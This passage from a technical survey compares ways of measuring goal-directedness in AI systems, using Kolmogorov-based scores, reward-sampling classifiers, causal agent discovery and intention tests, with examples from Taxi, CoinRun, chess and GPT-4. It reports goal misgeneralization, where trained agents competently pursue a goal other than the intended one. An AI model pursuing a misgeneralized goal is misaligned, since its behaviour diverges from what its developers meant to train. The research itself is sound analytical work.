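K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object. The maximum runs over all computable utility functions U and all universal computers M, where M determines the agent's prior beliefs about the world. The minimum runs over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π.

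Suppose a goal and a set of beliefs take 1,000 bits to write down, and the simplest policy that does as well as the observed system takes 5,000. The score is then at least the difference, 4,000 bits. Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The definition also excludes contrived goals, because a utility function that rewards whatever the policy does takes about as many bits as the policy itself, so the difference is around zero.

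The formula requires a search through infinitely many goals and computers, and each step of that search requires the Kolmogorov complexity of every competing policy, which no program can compute in general. The beliefs derived from M are uncomputable too. Kosoy calls the definition tentative and says little is known about its properties beyond a few simple ones.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, which matters for game-playing programs. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every line to the end. Since a computable policy cannot score much above the length of its own shortest program, perfect chess would get a low score. Kosoy expects that a usable version will need a complexity measure that accounts for limited computing resources.

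### Xu and Rivera's ratio

In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) say that Kosoy's definitions seem incomputable and propose a definition that a classifier can estimate. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) develop this definition further and try it on small random environments, tree search in a game and a language model.

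Since some reward function fits any policy, Xu and Rivera ask how likely a policy is to turn up when someone draws a goal at random and optimises for it. They define three ways of sampling a policy:

- **Uniform policy sampling (UPS)** picks an action at random in every state.
- **Uniform reward sampling (URS)** gives every transition between states a random reward between −1 and 1, then picks a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
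- **Uniform sparsity sampling (USS)** does the same but rewards only some of the transitions and leaves the others at or near zero.

The results of these procedures are random policies, dense-reward policies and sparse-reward policies. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under two of the procedures, for example

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS).

The ratio runs from 0 to infinity, and a value of 1 means that the policy is as likely to result from random rewards as from a uniform random choice among all policies. An environment with ten states and four actions has 4^10 policies, or about a million. If random rewards led to a particular policy three times in a million draws, its ratio would be about 3.

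Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity, since a reward function that assigns values to only a few transitions is simpler than one that assigns values to all of them. They also expect sparse rewards to favour far-sighted policies. An agent can collect plenty of reward nearby when every transition has its own reward, but it may have to travel a long way when only a few transitions are rewarded.

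Nobody can count how often each policy comes up in a large environment, so they estimate the ratio indirectly. They generate equal numbers of policies with the two procedures and train a classifier to tell which procedure produced each one. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of coming from the more goal-directed procedure, Bayes' rule turns that into

G(π) = p / (1 − p).

For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4. If comparing sparse with random directly pushes p too close to 0 or 1, the classifier can instead estimate the ratio of sparse to dense and the ratio of dense to random, which may each be easier to estimate. Multiplying them gives the ratio of sparse to random.

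The probability p corresponds to Orseau and colleagues' probability of "agent", with random policies in place of devices. The device mixture is more demanding and, as Xu and Rivera acknowledge, more elegant. In the dense-to-random ratio, the rival is again random choice, and in the sparse-to-dense ratio, both sides pursue a goal. Neither ratio compares a goal with a regular but purposeless rule such as following walls.

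### Results in random environments

For the first experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 Markov decision processes with ten states and four actions. Taking a given action in a given state always led to the same next state, and every state had at least one action that kept the agent there. In half of the environments they computed an optimal policy for sparse random rewards, and in the other half they picked a policy at random.

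They then trained classifiers on different descriptions of the policies. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, followed by the number of states directly reachable from those it visited, and then the number of steps it took to settle into a loop. Combining features added only 0.01 to 0.04 to the accuracy, and a neural network did hardly better than simple logistic regression.

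Policies that stayed put were less likely to come from a reward function, and policies that visited well-connected states were more likely to. Xu and Rivera connect this, with what they call weak confidence, to Alexander Turner and colleagues' earlier finding that optimal policies tend to keep their options open. The result makes sense, because an agent pursuing a particular reward usually has to move to reach it. But it also means that a classifier can do well by detecting movement, regardless of where the policy is going.

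Two further results show limits to the ratio's usefulness. Xu and Rivera's classifiers failed to distinguish sparse-reward from dense-reward policies in these environments. This may be because the sparse rewards were not very sparse. The number of rewarded transitions was random, and on average half of all transitions had a reward. Xu, Ngo and Soto had found that the sparse-to-random and dense-to-random ratios were almost equal, which would give a classifier little basis for telling the two kinds of policy apart.

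The other limit appeared in environments with less structure, where each action led to a random mixture of next states. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions, and the most common optimal policy came up between one and three times. Policies optimal for some random goal were spread almost as evenly as policies picked at random, and making the rewards sparser did not change this. In such an environment, nearly every policy would score about 1. If these environments had about a million possible policies, like the others, 10,000 draws could have missed a weaker pattern. Still, the ratio seems to distinguish between policies only when the environment has the right structure.

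### Tree search in the Taxi game

Taxi is a game in which a taxi drives on a small grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. It has 500 states and six actions: four moves, picking up and dropping off. A delivery earns 20 points, an illegal pick-up or drop-off loses 10, and every other step loses 1.

The environment is too large for Xu and Rivera to sample optimal policies uniformly, so they trained policies by Q-learning, which fills in a table with the expected long-run reward for each action in each state. The policy then takes the action with the highest entry. They trained 50 tables on dense random rewards and 50 on sparse ones, in which only 1% of the states had a substantial reward. They then trained an ensemble of 40 graph neural networks to distinguish the two groups using only the policies. The classifiers succeeded in this environment, and the best made few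 errors on policies held back from training.

The classifiers might have succeeded at that task by detecting some other trace of how the policies came about, rather than goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera therefore tested the classifiers on other kinds of policies, for which they expected particular results.

Xu and Rivera produced one kind of policy with Q-learning on the real Taxi rewards and another with Monte Carlo tree search, which ran for 1,000 iterations and used the Q-learning policies to play out its continuations. They expected tree search to score higher for goal-directedness because researchers often cite it as a model of what a goal-directed system does internally. It scored about the same as the Q-learning policies, and the classifiers were less confident about it.

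That similarity has several possible explanations. The classifiers received only the action chosen in each state, not the search itself. After 20,000 episodes of training, Q-learning plays Taxi almost perfectly, which leaves tree search little to improve. Any measure of behaviour must give the same score to two policies that choose the same actions. But for one comparison of dense-reward with random policies, Xu and Rivera trained the Taxi policies for only ten episodes, to avoid numerical problems, and search should have had much more to add in that case.

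The classifiers' training data may also have contributed. Xu and Rivera had added tree-search policies to both the sparse and the dense groups so that the classifiers would not simply measure how much training a policy had received. Because search appeared under both labels, the classifiers may have learned to ignore it.

The classifiers used for the ratio of sparse to dense put the policies trained on Taxi firmly in the dense group, even though Taxi has a clear goal and a fairly sparse reward. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because a taxi can collect the reward for a delivery only once, whereas the sparse training policies could return to a rewarded state repeatedly. When they rewarded 10% of the states in the sparse group instead of 1%, all the test policies moved much closer to that group.

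An earlier version of the test gave the opposite result. In *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), Xu placed the sparse rewards only on the states that end a game. Taxi policies with fewer than about 10,000 episodes of training then looked more sparse than dense. The two versions differ in other details, but the reversal suggests that the score depends heavily on what the classifier was trained to label as sparse.

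### Scrambled policies

The most damaging test is based on an idea from John Wentworth's comment on the first version of the definition. An agent with a distant goal should not move from A to B when it could stay at A, and then move back to A when it could stay at B. The first move implies that it values B more than A, and the second implies the opposite.

Xu and Rivera took policies trained on Taxi and changed 70 to 80 of their 500 actions at random, so that the taxi got stuck in loops that no distant goal could explain. They expected lower scores, but the scores stayed roughly the same.

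Xu and Rivera then swapped all the actions of the scrambled policies in pairs. In Taxi, this swaps north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. The scores still did not change. They took this as strong evidence that their classifiers were measuring something other than Wentworth's kind of consistency, such as how often a policy stays where it is. A policy that stays put in a given state still does so after the swap.

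A related test supports this reading. Xu and Rivera changed the Taxi policies by replacing about half of the actions that kept the agent in place with actions that moved it. They expected this to make the policies look less goal-directed, because good policies should often stay in high-reward states. Instead, the classifiers placed the changed policies even more firmly among the dense-reward policies than they had placed the originals.

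Wentworth's criterion may be the wrong standard for judging the classifiers, because it assumes that all the reward lies in the distant future, while a taxi loses a point at every step. When Xu and Rivera checked a Q-table during training on Taxi, it moved further from the criterion as training went on. This defends the classifiers only in part, because any correct definition of goal-directedness should score a taxi differently if it reverses all its moves.

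Xu's earlier post reported that the classifiers' ratings of tree search and of scrambled policies agreed with intuition. In the later paper, Xu and Rivera say that the explanations and the generalization tests in Taxi are in an appendix because they are "incomplete/inconclusive". They also advise against putting much weight on either the positive or the negative results, because there is no agreed set of examples to check such a classifier against. In the main text they are more optimistic and describe the classifiers as measuring a consistent property. The scrambling tests give more support to the cautious view.

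### Sparse and dense losses in Llama-2-7B

A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to list its action for each, and no one can sample its optimal policies for random rewards. Xu and Rivera replaced the reward functions with training losses. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The dense loss is the usual one for language models, the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the correct text, averaged over all tokens. The sparse loss is the same cross-entropy for only one or ten tokens, picked at random from each text. Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier on the models' activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes a text) to tell which loss each model had been fine-tuned with.

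Xu and Rivera tested the classifier on copies of Llama that they had fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems, Orca-Math, to check that it had not merely learned something about GSM8K. It rated models trained on one token as the most sparse, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on all tokens. The order was the same when the classifier's training data included ten-token models but no one-token models. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70% for the dense loss, and repeating the experiment with another random seed made almost no difference.

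They also tried the classifier on a model trained by direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to favour the better of two answers. They counted this method as sparse because it gives one training signal for a whole answer. The classifier also labelled it sparse, with about 66% accuracy, which they call a tentative result.

That figure is hard to interpret because all the activations came from a model that counted as sparse, so a classifier that generally tended to answer "sparse" would also do well. Results from a comparable model that counted as dense would have shown how strong that tendency was, but Xu and Rivera do not report any. There was also no clear prediction to compare the result with. In the earlier post, Xu had guessed that models trained this way would not look very coherent, because the method has no explicit reward function.

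The ordering of the three losses is better evidence that the classifier detects something real, but it does not show that this has to do with goals. Xu and Rivera tested only one kind of model and warn that the classifier may have learned to detect traces of their fine-tuning procedure.

### Why the two scores are different quantities

Xu and Rivera use the same formula, the ratio of sparse to dense, for Taxi and for Llama. What goes into the formula is different in each case:

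| | Taxi | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier receives | The action chosen in each of 500 states | Activations inside the network |
| The sparse group | Policies trained with rewards in 1% of states | Models trained on one or ten tokens per text |
| The dense group | Policies trained with rewards in all states | Models trained on every token |

The Taxi score, MEG, and Orseau and colleagues' test depend only on behaviour, so two programs that choose the same action in every state get the same result, whether or not they search. The Llama score depends on the network's internals, so two models that write identical text could get different scores.

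A reward also differs from a loss. In Taxi, a reward depends on the state an action leads to, and an action can be worthwhile because of a reward many steps later. The loss used for Llama compares each prediction with a token already in the training text. The prediction does not affect the text that follows, so a loss on only a few tokens does not call for planning the way a reward in only a few states does.

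The difference goes further, although Xu and Rivera do not discuss it. Two random reward functions in Taxi, one sparse and one dense, usually favour different policies. But the loss on one randomly chosen token is, on average, equal to the loss on all the tokens:

E[L_sparse] = L_dense.

If the text has 100 tokens, for example, each is chosen with probability 1/100, so the average sparse loss is the mean loss over the text. A model that minimised one loss on average would also minimise the other. The sparse loss gives a noisier signal at each step, which can leave traces in the network, but it does not set a simpler or more distant goal. The classifier may therefore be detecting how noisy the training was.

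Xu and Rivera describe the definition as a general guideline rather than a strict formula, and say that it becomes more approximate as the experiments become more complex. In Taxi, a value of 4 would mean that a policy is four times as likely to come from the sparse group as from the dense group. For Llama, the same value would be the corresponding ratio for a set of activations and a way of fine-tuning, so the two values cannot be usefully compared.

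In principle, a researcher could compare language models with tree-search policies more closely by describing each of the 500 Taxi states to a language model, asking for an action, and giving the resulting table to the same classifier that scored the tree-search policies. Both scores would then describe a table of actions for each state. Xu and Rivera did not try this, and with their present classifiers a language model that always sent the taxi the wrong way might score as high as one that delivered the passenger.

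## Causal tests of whether behaviour follows its consequences

When a goal and a purposeless rule predict the same behaviour, an experiment can distinguish them by changing what the actions achieve, for example by moving the cheese that a mouse has always found on the left. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

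A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure that takes experimental results and returns a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are utilities, and which of them belong to the same agent. They prove that the procedure is correct under certain assumptions and work through several examples by hand, but they did not run it on a trained system.

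### A mouse on ice

In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of reaching the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of slipping to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

The mouse's choice D affects its final position X, which affects its utility U. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left.

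Kenton and colleagues give each of these variables a **mechanism variable**, marked with a tilde, which sets how the variable depends on its causes. X̃ is the slipperiness of the ice, Ũ is where the cheese tends to be, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. Going left becomes the better choice if an experimenter changes Ũ so that the cheese is on the left nine times out of ten, or changes X̃ so that the mouse slips three times out of four. If the experimenter makes both changes, going right is best again.

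The mouse can adapt only if it can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining many repeated trials. If the ice changes for all later trials, the mouse can learn this from experience and settle on a new decision rule, so the change is an intervention on a mechanism. Pushing the mouse to the left in a single trial, after it has finished learning, changes X but not X̃ and leaves the decision rule unchanged.

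### From experiments to decisions and utilities

The first step is to find which variables affect which. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter fixes all the others, changes the first and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it does for any setting of the fixed variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery. The mouse example has six variables, including the mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check, each under many settings of the other four variables.

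The result includes the arrows D → X and X → U, and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable. It also includes X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, because the mouse changes its decision rule when either the ice or the location of the cheese changes. These last two arrows show that the mouse adapts, but they don't show what it wants, because it responds to the ice only to get the cheese.

To find out what an agent values for its own sake, the procedure looks for **terminal edges**. An arrow from a mechanism W̃ to a mechanism Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

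- Ṽ still responds to W̃ after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything else.
- Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ after the experimenter has stopped V from affecting anything else.

The arrow Ũ → D̃ meets both conditions. The utility has no further effects to remove, so the mouse still follows the cheese. If the mouse's choice did not affect where it ended up, it would have no reason to choose differently when the cheese moved. The arrow X̃ → D̃ is not terminal, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position did not affect whether it got the cheese.

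The procedure labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them. The procedure therefore labels D a decision, X a chance variable and U a utility.

A system can contain more than one agent. In actor-critic training, a common form of reinforcement learning, a component called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor chooses actions based on those estimates. Kenton and colleagues find that both components are agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of its estimates. When the environment changes, the critic responds directly by revising its estimates, and the actor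 responds only to the revised estimates.

### What the proof assumes

The proof that the procedure returns the right diagram rests on five assumptions:

- Every agent plays optimally after any change the experimenter makes.
- An agent that has several equally good decision rules chooses among them in a fixed order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges leading into them.
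- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and the agents can learn of the change.
- The decisions and utilities of each agent are connected to one another and not to those of other agents.

The assumption of optimal play is the hardest to meet outside simple examples. A weak chess player may want to win under a new rule but still play as before because it cannot work out what the rule implies. Kenton and colleagues also give milder conditions. The experimenter must include the utility or something that leads to it, the change must alter the best policy, and the agent must be able to respond. Under these conditions, the procedure still finds every real decision, but it may label other variables as decisions.

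The assumption about connections fails when a human and a robot work towards the same utility. The procedure then treats them as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider a mistake and hope to correct.

### Why a frozen policy is generally not an agent

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room is cold. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

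Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict about reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. After training, the policy is frozen and generally will not adapt if the effects of its actions change. They accept that including the process that created a system may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to that process.

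Causal tests differ greatly from measures that rely only on behaviour, because they check whether a system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. In CliffWorld, an optimal policy is a fixed table of actions, and it gets a high MEG score regardless of how it would behave if the wind changed. Kenton and colleagues object to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices for the same reason. The comparison considers only what a system does, so it may count the pipe-blocking rock in Kenton and colleagues' example as an agent. They add that when a system makes only one choice between two options, a goal can't describe its behaviour more briefly than a rule would, but even such a simple policy can adapt when the consequences of its actions change.

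The words "in general" allow for frozen systems that can take in new information about the effects of their actions, as some game-playing programs and all prompted language models can.

### Applying the definition to chess programs and language models

Kenton and colleagues do not discuss chess programs or language models, and no one appears to have run their procedure on either, so the implications of their definition for these systems are inferences, not experimental findings. A convenient test case is a version of chess in which the player who gets checkmated wins. The pieces move as before, but the final positions are scored differently, so only the mechanism of the utility changes.

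Suppose AlphaZero's trained network plays without search, always choosing the move it gives the highest probability. Its input describes the board and some of the game's history, but not how the result will count, so it would play the same moves under the new rule. The network is therefore not an agent, but its training process is, because self-play under the new rule would have produced a different network.

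A program that filters out illegal moves is a slightly harder case. If a new rule banned castling, the filter would remove castling moves and the program's play would change. But the filter would remove them even if moves had no influence on the game, so the arrow from the rule to the policy would not be terminal, and the program would be obeying the ban without pursuing a goal.

AlphaZero's search simulates continuations with rules that its programmers supply. If they reversed the part of the code that scores finished games, the search would avoid a checkmate it would previously have chosen. The policy would change even though the network's weights stayed the same, so the program would count as an agent.

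The program would adapt imperfectly, however, because most simulated continuations stop at an unfinished position, which the network still evaluates as it would in ordinary chess. Far from the end of the game, the program would keep choosing moves that lead to good positions under the old rule, which falls short of the optimal play that the proof assumes. If the organisers of a match changed the rule without anyone changing the code, the program would not adapt at all.

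A language model's weights are also fixed while it plays, but a sentence in the prompt can tell it about the new rule. It meets the definition if it then tries to get itself checkmated, but not if it keeps playing normal strong moves. Unlike with the bare network, we need an experiment to find out whether it meets the definition.

The experiment would need a control, because any added sentence can alter what a language model writes. One control, based on the conditions for a terminal edge, is to tell the model that a coin toss will decide the winner whatever moves it makes, before reversing the meaning of checkmate. A model that plays for the result would then have no reason to respond to the reversal. If the reversal changed the model's moves as much as it did without the coin toss, the model would probably be reacting to the wording.

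### Relabelling the variables

The results for the search program and the language model depend on what counts as the policy. Both systems apply a fixed procedure to everything they receive, including the rules. If the rules count as part of the situation, like the board position, a new rule changes the moves but not the policy. If the rules count as a mechanism, the policy changes with them.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom (MacDermott and Everitt) also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, make this a general objection to the definition. They point out that it doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism, and that the same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables. In their example, a mouse sees the cheese and moves left or right, which has the same causal structure as the mouse on the ice. The procedure finds an agent only if the diagram labels some of the variables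 as mechanisms, even though the causal relationships are the same either way.

Kenton and colleagues' picture of repeated trials suggests a partial answer, which is to treat whatever stays the same from trial to trial as a mechanism. This works well for a board game, where the position changes with every move but the rules stay fixed for the whole match. It works less well for a language model, which receives the rules and the position in the same prompt, often with every move, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as part of the policy and what counts as part of the situation.

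MacDermott and colleagues also object that the procedure gives a yes-or-no answer, although systems seem to be goal-directed to different degrees, and that it is hard to apply in practice. MEG avoids both problems and doesn't require mechanism labels. They acknowledge that it measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions under which the system acts, so two policies that differ only in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

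A goal may therefore predict behaviour well only because it happens to match the real goal in those conditions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton and colleagues' could distinguish such a goal from the real one, and that MEG could be computed after such an intervention, but they leave this to future work. Their example of the problem comes from a video game.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

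In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it from the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" therefore predicted the same behaviour, and a measure computed on the training levels would have given both goals practically the same score.

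Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in spots the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to teach.

An agent that ignores the coin still often runs into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper attributes the small difference to the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, since it did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it. Without the baseline, a 59% success rate would look like moderately strong pursuit of the coin.

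The behaviour would also fit an agent heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. This is good evidence for "go right" over "go to the wall", because an agent trying to reach the wall would turn back once it was past it.

The agents were trained with an actor-critic method. The critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. In Kenton and colleagues' analysis, the actor acts to reach states that the critic rates highly, but the trained actor in CoinRun walked away from the position with the critic's highest rating. Their analysis applies to a system in which the actor can still adapt to the critic, and a frozen actor no longer adapts.

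Randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the agents pursue it far more reliably in the test levels, and doing so in more levels helped further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for coins anywhere in the level. These agents also have frozen weights, but they respond to where the coin is. Whether they are adapting their policy or applying a fixed policy to a new situation is again a matter of terminology.

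Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, which had learned to find a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

In another game, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened and needed a key for each one. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting every key had increased its reward only in training, where keys were scarce.

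### Two verdicts on a policy with the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues also applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to this kind of failure. They generated four types of path through a small grid and allowed every accessible square as a possible goal. As in Orseau and colleagues' own results, the lower score marks the better explanation:

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
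|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old location after it has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when the starting point changes | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start and in any location | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison separates a policy that has lost its abilities from one that competently goes to the wrong place. It classifies the second policy as an agent, because "wants to be in that square" describes its path well. Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a different answer if the experimenter changes which square earns the reward, because the policy still goes to the old one. If the experimenter instead blocked the way to the old square, a policy that found another route would show some sensitivity to the consequences of its actions. Anyone running a causal test therefore has to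 specify which consequences they are changing.

Langosco and colleagues did not compute these scores for CoinRun. They explain that in large environments, sensible prior weights for the possible goals are hard to choose and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

### Ward and colleagues' test of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that works without knowing the system's goal. In their account, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She would stop if they were guaranteed to grow anyway, so she intends their growth.

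The test also excludes side effects. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

For a system whose preferences are unknown, Ward and colleagues look for a change in behaviour. Let Γ(M) be the policy that the system follows in an environment M, and let M_O be the same environment with the outcome O guaranteed. In the simplest case, the system intends O if

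Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_O).

Under the full definition, several outcomes can form a reason together. For example, someone might give to charity partly to help and partly for the tax deduction, but would not give for either reason alone. The set of outcomes must be the smallest one that changes the behaviour, which excludes irrelevant outcomes.

Under this definition, almost any system that changes its behaviour may count as having intentions. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utilities if the system acts optimally after every intervention and switches policies only when that brings strictly more utility. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far real systems meet the optimality condition.

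#### The reinforcement-learning agents

Ward and colleagues applied their definition to the published CoinRun results rather than running new experiments on reinforcement-learning agents. The standard agent kept moving to the end of the level when the coin was elsewhere, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The agent trained with varied coin positions went for the coin instead, so they conclude that it did intend to get it. They note that they could not check every combination of outcomes, so the result for the standard agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

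They describe the intervention as placing the coin directly in front of the agent, whereas Langosco and colleagues describe random placement. Neither quite fits the definition, which requires that the agent get the coin whatever it does, because even a coin directly in front of the agent has to be picked up. Reaching the coin also ended the episode in the training levels. If the test levels kept that rule, an agent that ran into the coin would stop before the end of the level whatever its goal was. Moving the coin is closer to Kenton and colleagues' kind of intervention, which changes what an action leads to.

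#### GPT-4

Ward and colleagues tested a language model, GPT-4, by editing its prompts and comparing the answers. In one case, a user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

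In another case, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the question already mentioned a banana, it simply approved of the choice, but when the question mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. The apple is a useful control because it shows that mentioning a fruit was not enough to change the behaviour.

They also told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then dropped that aim once the user had said it and moved on to "banana". This fits the way the definition treats means to an end.

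A final example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The added sentence named the explosive, so GPT-4 may only then have recognised what the text was about. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

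In both readings, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Any test that describes a change to a language model in words has the same problem, including one that adds a new rule to a chess prompt. The problem does not arise when a programmer changes the code that a search program uses.

Ward and colleagues call these examples demonstrations. They show one exchange per condition and treat any difference in meaning as a change of policy. A proper test would repeat each condition and compare how often the answers differ. The examples illustrate the definition well but are weak evidence about GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced.

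Ward and colleagues apply the same definition to game-playing agents and language models but test them differently. In CoinRun, they move the coin and observe the agent's route. With GPT-4, they give it an extra sentence and check whether the meaning of its response changes.

### Game networks under altered rules

Games seem well suited to a common test because an experimenter can change a rule exactly and work out which moves have become better or worse. The most relevant study of a game network is *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, in which Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy the moves of the engine Stockfish. The network receives the position as a FEN string and returns a move without search or a legality filter.

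They tested the network on two variants of chess. Chess960 shuffles the pieces in the starting position but keeps the goal. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces, while White still has to checkmate Black. The network made legal moves 99.36% of the time in Chess960 and 95.96% of the time in Horde.

Its playing strength held up less well. In tournaments against five weakened versions of a search engine, it came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde. Stockfish could not play Horde because its search looks for a checkmate that Black cannot deliver, so Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, an engine with built-in support for variants. The substitution illustrates that search lets a program adapt to a new goal only if someone has programmed that goal into the search.

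Mészáros and colleagues see some adaptation in the network's play as Black, where it captures pieces and wins more often than as White. There were no draws, and their results table implies that it won 45 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. (They report 76 wins as Black in the text, but that is the total for both colours.) But every engine in the tournament did better as Black. The weakest version of Fairy-Stockfish, for example, won 93 games as Black and 40 as White.

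Capturing pieces is also usually a good idea in ordinary chess. The network's input contains the position but not the goal, so only the unusual position could have indicated that the goal had changed. The results are therefore consistent with the conclusion that a bare network is not an agent, but they do not test it cleanly. A cleaner test would keep the positions identical and change only the goal, but its outcome would be certain in advance because identical input gives an identical distribution over moves.

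### Language models under altered rules

A language model can at least read the new rules. Several recent studies are relevant to whether it acts on them, but most change the description of a game rather than the consequences of its moves.

In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played tic-tac-toe and Nim under rules that disguised the game but left every possible sequence of moves intact. Each model played 100 games per version, switching sides halfway through. The models made mistakes even in these simple games, but the disguise made little difference to how well they played. Summaries of their reasoning show that they often recognised the game from its rules.

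A player that follows consequences should play the same way when the game is disguised, since the consequences are the same. But so would a player that recognises tic-tac-toe and recalls good moves for it, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot rule this out. A version in which three in a row loses would be more informative, because moves recalled from the ordinary game would often be bad.

Familiar associations can also override the stated rules. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025), which examined twelve models over 4,752 rounds, reports that models playing a tower-defence game fell back on terms from the well-known *Plants vs. Zombies* even where these conflicted with the rules in the prompt. The researchers had to redesign the game to remove the verbal cues. A model that fails to adapt in this way may be pursuing the stated goal while misunderstanding the game.

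A model may also keep playing the same way because it fails to work out what the changed rules imply. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) gave four models formal descriptions of many games and asked them to predict the next state. The strongest models were generally accurate, but accuracy fell in games where more rules interact. An experimenter should therefore check that the model can predict what the new rule leads to before interpreting unchanged play as indifference to consequences. This check applies Kenton and colleagues' requirement that an agent be able to learn of the change.

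### The closest approaches to a common test

No published study appears to have made the same change to the consequences of moves for both a search-based game agent and a prompted language model and then measured their responses in the same way, though two lines of work come close.

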